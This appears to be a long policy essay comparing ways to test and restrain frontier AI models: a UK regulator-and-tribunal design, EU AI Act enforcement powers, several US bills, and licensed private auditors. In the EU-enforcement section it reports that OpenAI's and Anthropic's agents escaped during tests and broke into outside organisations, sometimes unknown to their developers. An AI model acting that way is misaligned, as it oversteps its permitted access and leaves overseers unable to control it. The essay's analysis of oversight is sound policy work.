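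On Friday the developer appeals to a tribunal made up of a judge and two technical members. They hear the evidence in private, because publishing a working jailbreak would help people use it. The order stays in force during the appeal, because the appeal would be pointless if the launch went ahead on Monday. The tribunal can find that the institute's test was unsound, that the regulator misread the limit, or that a milder order would have been enough. It cannot rule that the limit is too strict; the developer would have to take that complaint to ministers and Parliament. Ministers cannot intervene for this one company, and can change the limit only in public and for every developer.

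The committee insists on the principle that companies, citizens and MPs should all be able to find out who set the limit and why, how to contest a decision, and who must respond when a developer exceeds it, the Society for Computers & Law reports. The length of the delay and the make-up of the tribunal are details that Parliament could settle differently.

Under the present system, what happened in that same week would depend on the developer. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Duff Gordon told the October hearing OpenAI would give the highest priority to a warning from the institute or the intelligence services, and could pause the training or deployment of a model it controlled. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of those bodies produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous. The promises are welcome, and the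 companies may well keep them. But the company decides whether the evidence is convincing, and it may remain unconvinced, as the developer in the example did.

Both men also warned that a company cannot always switch off a model that somebody else is hosting. This matters less in the week before launch, when the developer usually still controls the weights. After launch, an order might have to go to cloud companies as well. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the week before release is the last chance to act effectively.

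### Two partial versions in the United States

Some American proposals would create only one of the two powers. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated a framework that would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release.

Under such a rule, the developer in the example would have to hand over the model and would learn about the jailbreak, but could still launch on Monday. The test would still be useful, because a company that released the model anyway could hardly claim in a later lawsuit that it did not know of the danger. The finding might also prompt another part of government to act, since the Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. But Congress did not design export controls for this purpose, and the testers and the officials who apply the controls both answer to the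 commerce secretary. The result would be an improvised version of the British design, with less separation between testing and enforcement.

The American center would also need more money. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV. If the law made every leading developer submit its models to a center with that budget, the tests could easily become a formality. A superficial test that finds nothing might be worse than no test if it reassures people.

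The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems. CAISI's testers are in a different department, so the bill would, in a sense, separate testing from the power to give orders. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

In November, a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a similar power for state officials. It would let them order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel recognized that this power would be of little use on its own, so it also recommended that developers of large systems show they can shut down their models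 in an emergency and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

An emergency power like California's would not help in the week before launch, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The model is still on its developer's servers, and the danger is that strangers might misuse it later. Officials could act after someone had misused it, but only if they found out in time and the developer still controlled every copy. For this kind of danger, a limited power to delay a release is more useful than a stronger power to end it afterwards.

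### Whether the regulator could think for itself

The design depends on a regulator that exercises its own judgement, and critics can fairly doubt that it would. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Such people are scarce and hard to keep. Geoffrey Irving, whom TIME interviewed as the institute's chief scientist, gave evidence at the October hearing as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). A new regulator would have to recruit from the same pool.

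If the regulator fails to hire its own technical experts, its lawyers and administrators will receive a report on jailbreaks that they cannot assess, and they will do whatever it seems to call for. The institute would then in practice be giving the orders that the regulator signs, and nobody would be properly accountable. If the regulator succeeds, it may take the institute's best people, and developers may have to explain the same model to two sets of experts. A natural response is to make the institute itself the regulator, which *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) proposes because the institute already has the expertise. The EU has combined the two functions in the European Commission.

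Supporters of this split reply that judging a test takes less expertise than running one. Judges can decide cases about surgery or bridge design without being surgeons or engineers, because each side brings experts who challenge the other's evidence. The regulator would similarly have the institute's findings and a response from the developer, which knows the model better than anyone and has a strong incentive to find flaws in those findings. A small technical staff could follow that argument and question the testers' choice of method without having to discover jailbreaks themselves.

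Some deference is reasonable. If the institute reports that the virologist judged 40 of 50 answers correct, the regulator should normally accept that figure. It should not let the institute decide whether 40 is too many, because ministers set the limit so that the regulator would not have to rely on the institute for that judgment. If the regulator occasionally allowed a launch despite an alarming report, and gave its reasons, that would be one sign that it was doing its job.

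This reply works well when the institute has been too strict, because the developer will complain, but badly when the institute has been too lenient. If the testers miss a dangerous capability, the developer has no wish to correct them, and the regulator hears two sets of experts agree that there is no problem. The comparison with courts fails here because nobody is arguing for the people who might be harmed.

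The regulator therefore needs a way to get a second opinion. It could commission another evaluator to test a sample of the models that the institute has passed, or ask a foreign institute to do it. The Australian committee already suggests that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of institutes, so relying on one another's tests is not far-fetched. A second test would cost money and take time, and a week before launch there might be time for only one test. The regulator would then depend heavily on the institute, even if the statute made them independent of each other.

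## The case for one body that both tests and orders

If a regulator will depend on the institute's tests anyway, it may be simpler to let the people who run the tests give the orders. The EU has chosen this arrangement, and some American and British proposals are similar. Supporters argue that whoever understands a model should be able to act on what they find, because passing a case between offices takes time and loses knowledge.

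The delay caused by having two bodies is easy to exaggerate. In the example of the jailbreak a week before launch, the institute reported on Monday and the regulator decided on Thursday. But most of that time was spent waiting for the developer's reply, and a single body would have had to wait for it too.

Knowledge is harder to hand over, because testers who have spent two weeks with a model know things that never reach their report, such as which refusals nearly failed and which tests ran out of time. This knowledge matters most when choosing a remedy. The regulator in the example considered letting the developer launch the model if it could reliably switch off answers on virology. The testers, who had just watched one filter fail, were the best judges of whether it could. A single body can also plan its tests around the decision it has to make, whereas a separate institute may measure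 something that doesn't settle whether the model crosses the legal limit.

Two bodies can reduce these losses by lending each other staff, and a large single body also has handovers, from testers to lawyers to whoever signs the order. So the case for merging them depends a good deal on how the merged body works internally.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models in the EU. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, it is a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The same institution therefore tests models, orders changes and imposes fines. EU law limits how much discretion the Commission could have handed to a separate agency.

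Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

A case can start with the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel must vote for the alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member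 states sit, and decides whether to act. An alert puts no duty on the developer, so the developer has nothing to contest yet.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information for the panel's own work. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer can ask for an extension, with reasons, before the deadline passes.

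Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board, to check compliance when the information it already has is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access through an API (an interface that lets one program query another) or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

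Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. It can settle access to weights and logging by decision, whereas British officials asked for weights in 2023 and gave up, and had to negotiate over logs.

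The developer can object to an outside expert, for instance because the expert had a contract with a rival in the previous year. But the Commission rules on the objection, and it may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the developer's evidence is "manifestly and unequivocally" conclusive.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although the article uses the word "request". The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not attach that condition to withdrawal, which needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*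 (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change what they do.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives to companies selling ordinary products. Developers can learn what a case against them is about, respond to it and challenge the result, as RGPD's *Article 94* explains. The authority must normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

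Fines come last, and *Article 101* sets the same maximum for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a request for measures. For a large developer, that maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. Before fining a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The draft rules allowed only 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents on the Commission's file without redactions.

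The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. In the week before launch, the Commission's evaluators could find the jailbreak and the Commission could forbid the release the same day. It would need a prima facie finding that the developer had broken the Act, probably by failing to reduce a systemic risk. Because the Act sets no limit for biological advice, the Commission would not have to show that the model had crossed one. The Commission itself would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough. In the British committee's plan, ministers would make that judgement.

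A developer might well challenge such an order in court. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, but neither mentions interim measures. The Commission would have to persuade the judges that "detailed arrangements" include a power to block a model.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The AI Office spent that year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff ask developers how they assess and reduce risks and discuss their answers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and predicts that they will continue or intensify, with formal powers reserved for when talks are not enough.

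According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

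The second set is a fair example of how a combined body can work. The same office that invites a company to a friendly discussion will send a formal demand if the company stays away. A purely technical institute cannot send such a demand, and a separate regulator could do so only if the institute reported which companies had not cooperated.

Mätzler notes that the Office called its letters "Simple request for information". The name is confusing because elsewhere in the Act a company can ignore a "simple" request, although it risks a fine if it answers falsely. For general-purpose models, Article 91 obliges the developer to answer, and Article 101 provides for a fine if it doesn't.

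DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that every company had replied to the August requests. By then the summer's break-ins were more urgent for the Office. OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had got into three other organisations. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

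Reports disagree about whether this was the EU AI Office's first request. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had sent requests about the incidents by mid-October because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company and dates their replies to 24 November.

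The companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give a full picture. EU officials had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The legal power to question companies was useful once officials knew about an incident, because the companies had to answer, but it is of limited use when officials don't know there is anything to ask about.

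Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

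The EU's AI Office may not yet be ready to carry out a demanding evaluation. In September it was still building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The British institute, which has no power to compel developers, has been testing frontier models since 2023. The AI Office is the main working example of a body that combines both roles. It has used its power to demand information but has not yet shown publicly that it can turn a test into an order, which is the step that combining the roles was supposed to improve.

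The Commission has not been quick either. The earliest date for formal proceedings is about five months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A new office with new powers deserves some patience, and these incidents were over before it asked about them. But handovers between institutions cannot explain the delay, because there were none. The Commission has a longer record of enforcing the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers in 2023, and that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, two years after opening the case. Most of the time in such cases is spent gathering evidence and hearing the company's answer, which any fair procedure requires.

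The proceedings may also test how far the Act reaches. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts reject that reading, the Commission will have strong powers over models on the market but little power over the laboratories where the escapes took place.

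### Three other proposals

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a bill of 10 November 2026, would have the NSA review models before release. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for each review and could extend that by another 30. Developers would have to hand over information about each model's training, safety tests and planned release, and resubmit a model before deploying a substantially modified version. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others.

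Developers would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, so the bill would in effect let the agency that runs the tests also give the orders. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason for the NSA to run some of the tests, but not for it to decide what developers must do about the results. The agency also spies on foreign networks and could use a model that is good at finding software flaws, so developers might reasonably wonder whether all its recommendations would be about safety.

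Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the review deadline. This protects companies from a reviewer that blocks a model by never finishing, which is a real danger when one agency both tests models and can veto them. But an overworked agency would approve models by default, most likely the complicated ones that take longest to test. The opposite rule, which treats a missed deadline as a refusal, would let staff shortages block releases. The bill's rule seems better for routine releases, provided that someone can still issue an emergency order and that a developer cannot cause a missed deadline by answering questions slowly.

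In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part, and to hand over code, training data or weights if the department asked. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

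The bill penalises developers for staying out of the programme but sets no standard that a model has to meet, so a developer could submit its model, receive an alarming report and still launch. The Energy Department would therefore have the power to inspect but not the power to order, although the bill does tell it to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The daily penalty would also add up slowly. Christoph reckons that 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion. At $1 million a day, even $9 billion would take almost 25 years to accumulate, though the bill sets that daily figure as a minimum.

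Both bills face the same January deadline as the AI Kill Switch Act.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposes making Britain's AI Security Institute a regulator. This would keep the scarce experts in one place and would probably be quicker than setting up a new regulator. Given ControlAI's aim, speed matters, and so does power over training, because a system that humans cannot control may be dangerous before anyone tries to sell it.

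But developers might be less candid with an institute that could use its results against them. Some staff might also leave, since people who joined to do research may not want to spend their time writing reports that can withstand cross-examination. Parliament could reduce these risks by giving the institute a right of access first and adding the power to order later, once there was some evidence of how developers had reacted.

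### Investigator, prosecutor and judge

Lawyers have a standard objection to bodies like the Commission, which investigates a developer, draws up the accusations against it and then decides whether they are correct. Officials who have spent a year building a case will find it hard to conclude that it was wrong. Even if they are honest, they may run the tests most likely to confirm what they suspect and then give too much weight to the results.

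A body that wanted to justify an order it had already announced could keep testing a model until it found a problem. A red team is more likely to find a jailbreak the longer it tries, and graders can disagree about whether an answer is dangerous.

One reply is that a single body can divide its staff. One group would run the tests and sign the findings before any lawyer saw them, and another group, under a different manager, would decide what to do. The EU already does some of this in competition cases, which the Commission has investigated, prosecuted and decided for decades. A company can ask for an oral hearing, run by a hearing officer from outside the investigating team.

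The July rules for AI cases offer fewer safeguards. They provide for written observations but no oral hearing, and do not mention a hearing officer. The scientific panel can raise an alert, member states give their views through the Board, and outside experts may run the evaluation, but none of them decides the case. The file open to the developer excludes the Commission's and the panel's internal documents. If one of the Commission's testers had written to a colleague that the jailbreak test was badly designed, the developer would have no right to see the message.

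The Commission could fill these gaps fairly easily by adding a hearing officer and publishing its testers' findings separately from its decisions. But the more of this it did, the more it would resemble the British committee's design. The remaining advantage of a merger would be that the people who decide could call the testers into the room, and two separate bodies with a good working relationship could get most of that benefit.

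The other reply is that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, accepted a similar arrangement in 2011 in *Menarini v. Italy*. It held that a competition authority could impose a heavy fine without being a court, as long as a court with full powers could review the decision.

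Court review works well for fines, because a company that wins gets its money back. It works less well for orders. The Act gives the court unlimited jurisdiction only over fines. Judges can annul an unlawful order to withdraw a model, but they do not decide what the right order would have been, and on complex technical questions EU judges traditionally give the Commission some latitude. They can suspend an order while they consider a case, but they do not have to, and a full judgment may take years, by which time the model will be obsolete. Court review is therefore weakest for the order that might hurt a developer most. A tribunal with technical members that could rule within days, like the one in the example, would be a better safeguard, and a combined body could be subject to one.

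The Commission conducts the EU's trade policy as well as enforcing the AI Act, which creates a further difficulty that a merged British institute might avoid. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg suggests that the planned proceedings could raise tensions with Washington. Whether the Commission drops them or presses ahead, people will suspect that tariffs influenced the decision, even if the evidence fully justifies it. That suspicion would be weaker if an independent body made the decision.

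Court review also doesn't correct leniency, since no developer will appeal against a lenient decision. The EU guards against leniency rather better than a simple merger would. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge a formal complaint about the model's developer. If such a complaint leads to proceedings and the Commission wants to drop them, it must first let the complainant comment. The scientific panel can tell the Commission, with reasons, that it has missed something, but cannot make it act.

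## The case for licensed private auditors

A government that cannot hire enough testers could license private organisations to audit AI developers and make the audits mandatory. American bills call these auditors "independent verification organizations". Officials would decide who is fit to audit a developer and how to respond to a bad result, but they would not need their own red team.

A private auditor can pay close to industry salaries because developers cover its fees. A government also needs fewer experts to judge whether an auditor's methods are sound than to run every test itself. But private firms would recruit from the same small pool as the institutes. Josh Gottheimer's objection that outside testers lack security clearances also applies to any test that needs secret information about weapons. And a government short of testers can hire private ones itself, as the European Commission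 may do by appointing outside experts to evaluate a model. The shortage of talent is therefore a good argument for using private testers, but not for making them work for the companies they test.

Supporters also expect private auditors to adapt faster. An auditor can drop an outdated test without asking a minister, and one that works with a developer all year does not have to learn about a model in the week before launch. A public institute with a general right of access could also do both.

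Competition is a better argument. If one institute tests every model, its blind spots affect every model, whereas several auditors with different methods may catch one another's mistakes. That works only if more than one auditor tests the same model, but a developer would normally hire just one and might well prefer the one that finds least.

People who distrust government have a further reason to like this design. An administration that wanted to hurt a company would find it harder to pressure several private firms with reputations to protect than to pressure its own testers, but it would still control the firms' licences.

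### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed version of this plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the US House in July 2026. Its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to committee, and the bill faces the same January deadline as Gottheimer's.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Which audits a developer needs depends on its size, counting its affiliates, over the previous three years:

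- With revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, it must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. This auditor needs no licence.
- With revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, it must also hire a licensed auditor to assess, on a continuing basis, whether its safeguards are adequate.

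An independent laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold almost nothing would need neither audit, however dangerous its model.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a cyber-attack or another serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The assessment includes models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's rules may not cover.

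The licensed auditor can demand unredacted records, interviews with staff, access to systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the auditor must report any serious limit on its access. The bill does not expressly oblige the auditor to test the model. Licence applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the amount of hands-on testing would depend on which plans the government approved.

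At least every six months, the auditor must send a report simultaneously to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the auditor then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether a finding is reproducible.

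The bill does not require anyone to approve a model before its release. The auditor can only recommend changes, and the developer must respond to the recommendations but does not have to follow them. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and these might require more of developers.

The Secretary of Commerce has the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can act without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new written finding for each renewal. The developer can get a hearing within the department, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. Courts can't review the order until it is final,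 except on constitutional claims. Officials could no longer use other powers, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Suppose the auditor finds the universal jailbreak a week before launch. Even if it reports the same day, its opinion on the developer's fix might not arrive until two weeks after the model goes on sale, or one week after under the shorter deadlines that apply when new information overturns an earlier report. Only an emergency order would be quick enough. The Secretary could use one to limit sales to vetted customers. This would not require showing that an attack was close, because under the bill only the *risk* must be "present or impending". The developer's claim that all the advice is already in textbooks would matter a lot, since the bill does not count publicly available help.

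A developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day if it fails to hire a licensed auditor, denies an auditor access or misleads the government about its response. The maximum fine for breaking an emergency order is $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor's methods become obsolete, if it departs seriously from its approved plan, or if it loses its independence from the industry. If a client's model turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the auditor can keep its licence only if it shows that it had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

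### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft by Rep. Lori Trahan's office and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) show how much the sponsors changed in seven weeks.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
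| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Who licenses auditors and receives their reports | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Funding | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027–2029, plus fees | Fees to cover the cost of a register of developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Secretary of Commerce |
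| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws displaced | All those aimed at model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
| Duration of audit duties | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No protection |

The June draft would have given America's institute, CAISI, legal power over auditors, though not over developers. The July bill does not mention CAISI, so the center would presumably go on testing by agreement. The office that would oversee auditors instead looks fragile. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions sets up the Under Secretary's post, although the Under Secretary has to write all the rules. This weak legal basis could delay the audits indefinitely, because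 the duty to hire a licensed auditor starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. An administration that disliked the scheme could be slow to license anyone.

The advocacy group ARI called the July bill an improvement but objected that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public could report safety incidents to the Under Secretary, but an engineer who knew her employer was hiding records from its auditor would have no incident to report until something went wrong.

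According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

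### Certification as a bargain

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked briefly in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and certify the developers that met them. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The private body could decertify a developer that broke the standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

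A developer that refused an audit under the FRONTIER Act would face daily fines. Under Ball's plan, it would face no penalty and remain as exposed to lawsuits as it is now. The FRONTIER Act also gives legal protection to the auditor but not the developer.

The pressure Ball's offer puts on developers depends on the courts. If judges rarely hold a developer responsible for what its customers do, the protection is worth little and a careless company will stay uncertified. If judges often do, staying uncertified could be ruinous, and developers may feel they have no real choice. In both cases, people injured by misuse can no longer sue a certified developer, so they bear part of the loss under a bargain they never agreed to.

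California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. The original bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

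Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The sponsors' July summary of the FRONTIER Act, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 315 among the state laws the Act is meant to displace, so the July text could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Obernolte defends national rules as giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a fair point about conflicting state requirements, but it doesn't seem to justify displacing a state scheme before the federal one, which may start late, is in place.

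### A private firm with public backing

A licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act would be a private business that voters cannot remove, yet it could coerce the company that pays it. Its staff could demand confidential records, and the company would risk a daily fine by refusing. This is coercion even though the auditor would have to ask the government to seek the fine.

The payment matters because the market would be tiny. If six developers needed licensed auditors and three auditors shared the work equally, each auditor would have two clients and would lose half of them if one left. The bill forbids developers to tie the fee for the annual compliance audit to the findings, but it has no such rule for licensed auditors and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even with a fixed fee, a developer could still hire someone else next time. In an experiment in the Indian state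 of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they checked no longer chose or paid them.

Some of the bill's safeguards would help prevent or expose lenient audits. The auditor reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot get the findings softened first. An extra assessment could expose a lenient auditor if the Under Secretary had a different firm do it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the industry. Its reports might reveal a pattern of leniency, though too late to correct a particular audit.

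An auditor that could lose its licence has a reason to stand up to its client. But it can also protect itself by showing that it flagged a weakness before it caused harm, so it may decide to flag everything. A developer that receives 200 recommendations will not be able to tell from them which three are urgent.

The bill also largely gives up lawsuits as a safeguard. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without this immunity, since one claim could bankrupt them, but it leaves a careless auditor with little to lose except its licence. The bill also sets no fine for an auditor that knowingly lies in a report.

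A remaining objection is that a private auditor applying the bill's test would be deciding how much risk is acceptable. The British committee would leave that judgement to ministers, and American courts may limit how much of it Congress can hand to private bodies. The bill partly answers the objection by letting only the Secretary of Commerce issue orders. The Under Secretary could answer more of it by setting the limits in regulations, so that auditors only had to measure whether a model exceeded them.

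Auditors would mostly stop depending on the developers they inspect if the government assigned them and paid them from a levy on the industry. They would then compete for the government's approval, and officials could give more work to those that found real problems. But an administration could assign a harsh auditor to a company it dislikes, and private auditors were supposed to reduce that danger. Drawing lots among the licensed firms would take the choice away from both the government and developers, though it would sometimes send biology specialists to inspect a model whose main danger was hacking.

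## Whether expertise gives anyone a right to command

Suppose an institute's testers find a flaw in a model a week before launch and tell the developer not to release it until the flaw is fixed. People who want to turn Britain's AI Security Institute into a regulator often argue that it already has the experts. The testers' expertise is a good reason to believe them about the flaw, but it is less clear why it should oblige the developer to wait.

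### The expert/boss fallacy

Set out in steps, the argument from expertise runs as follows:

1. Some decisions about releasing a model are better than others.
2. The testers know better than the developer which decision is best.
3. Therefore, the developer has a duty to do what the testers tell it.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that whoever knows best what should be done has authority over everyone else. The philosopher David Estlund rejects that premise in *Democratic Authority* (2007). He argues that someone can accept both of the original premises and still ask, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

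A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government's authority, so defenders of that authority need another basis for it, and expertise is a tempting one.

Estlund grants that there are truths about what governments should do and that some people know them better than others. But he argues that this knowledge doesn't give them a right to rule, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Suppose one religion is true and its doctrines settle many political questions. If knowledge gave authority, its followers would have a right to rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. Estlund thinks that even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will", nobody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

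Estlund requires that a justification for authority be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A racist who believes that his own race should rule will reject equal rights, but his view is not qualified, so his objection carries no weight. A false view can still qualify. Atheism and Catholicism both do, although they cannot both be true. Estlund does not give a full list of what disqualifies a view.

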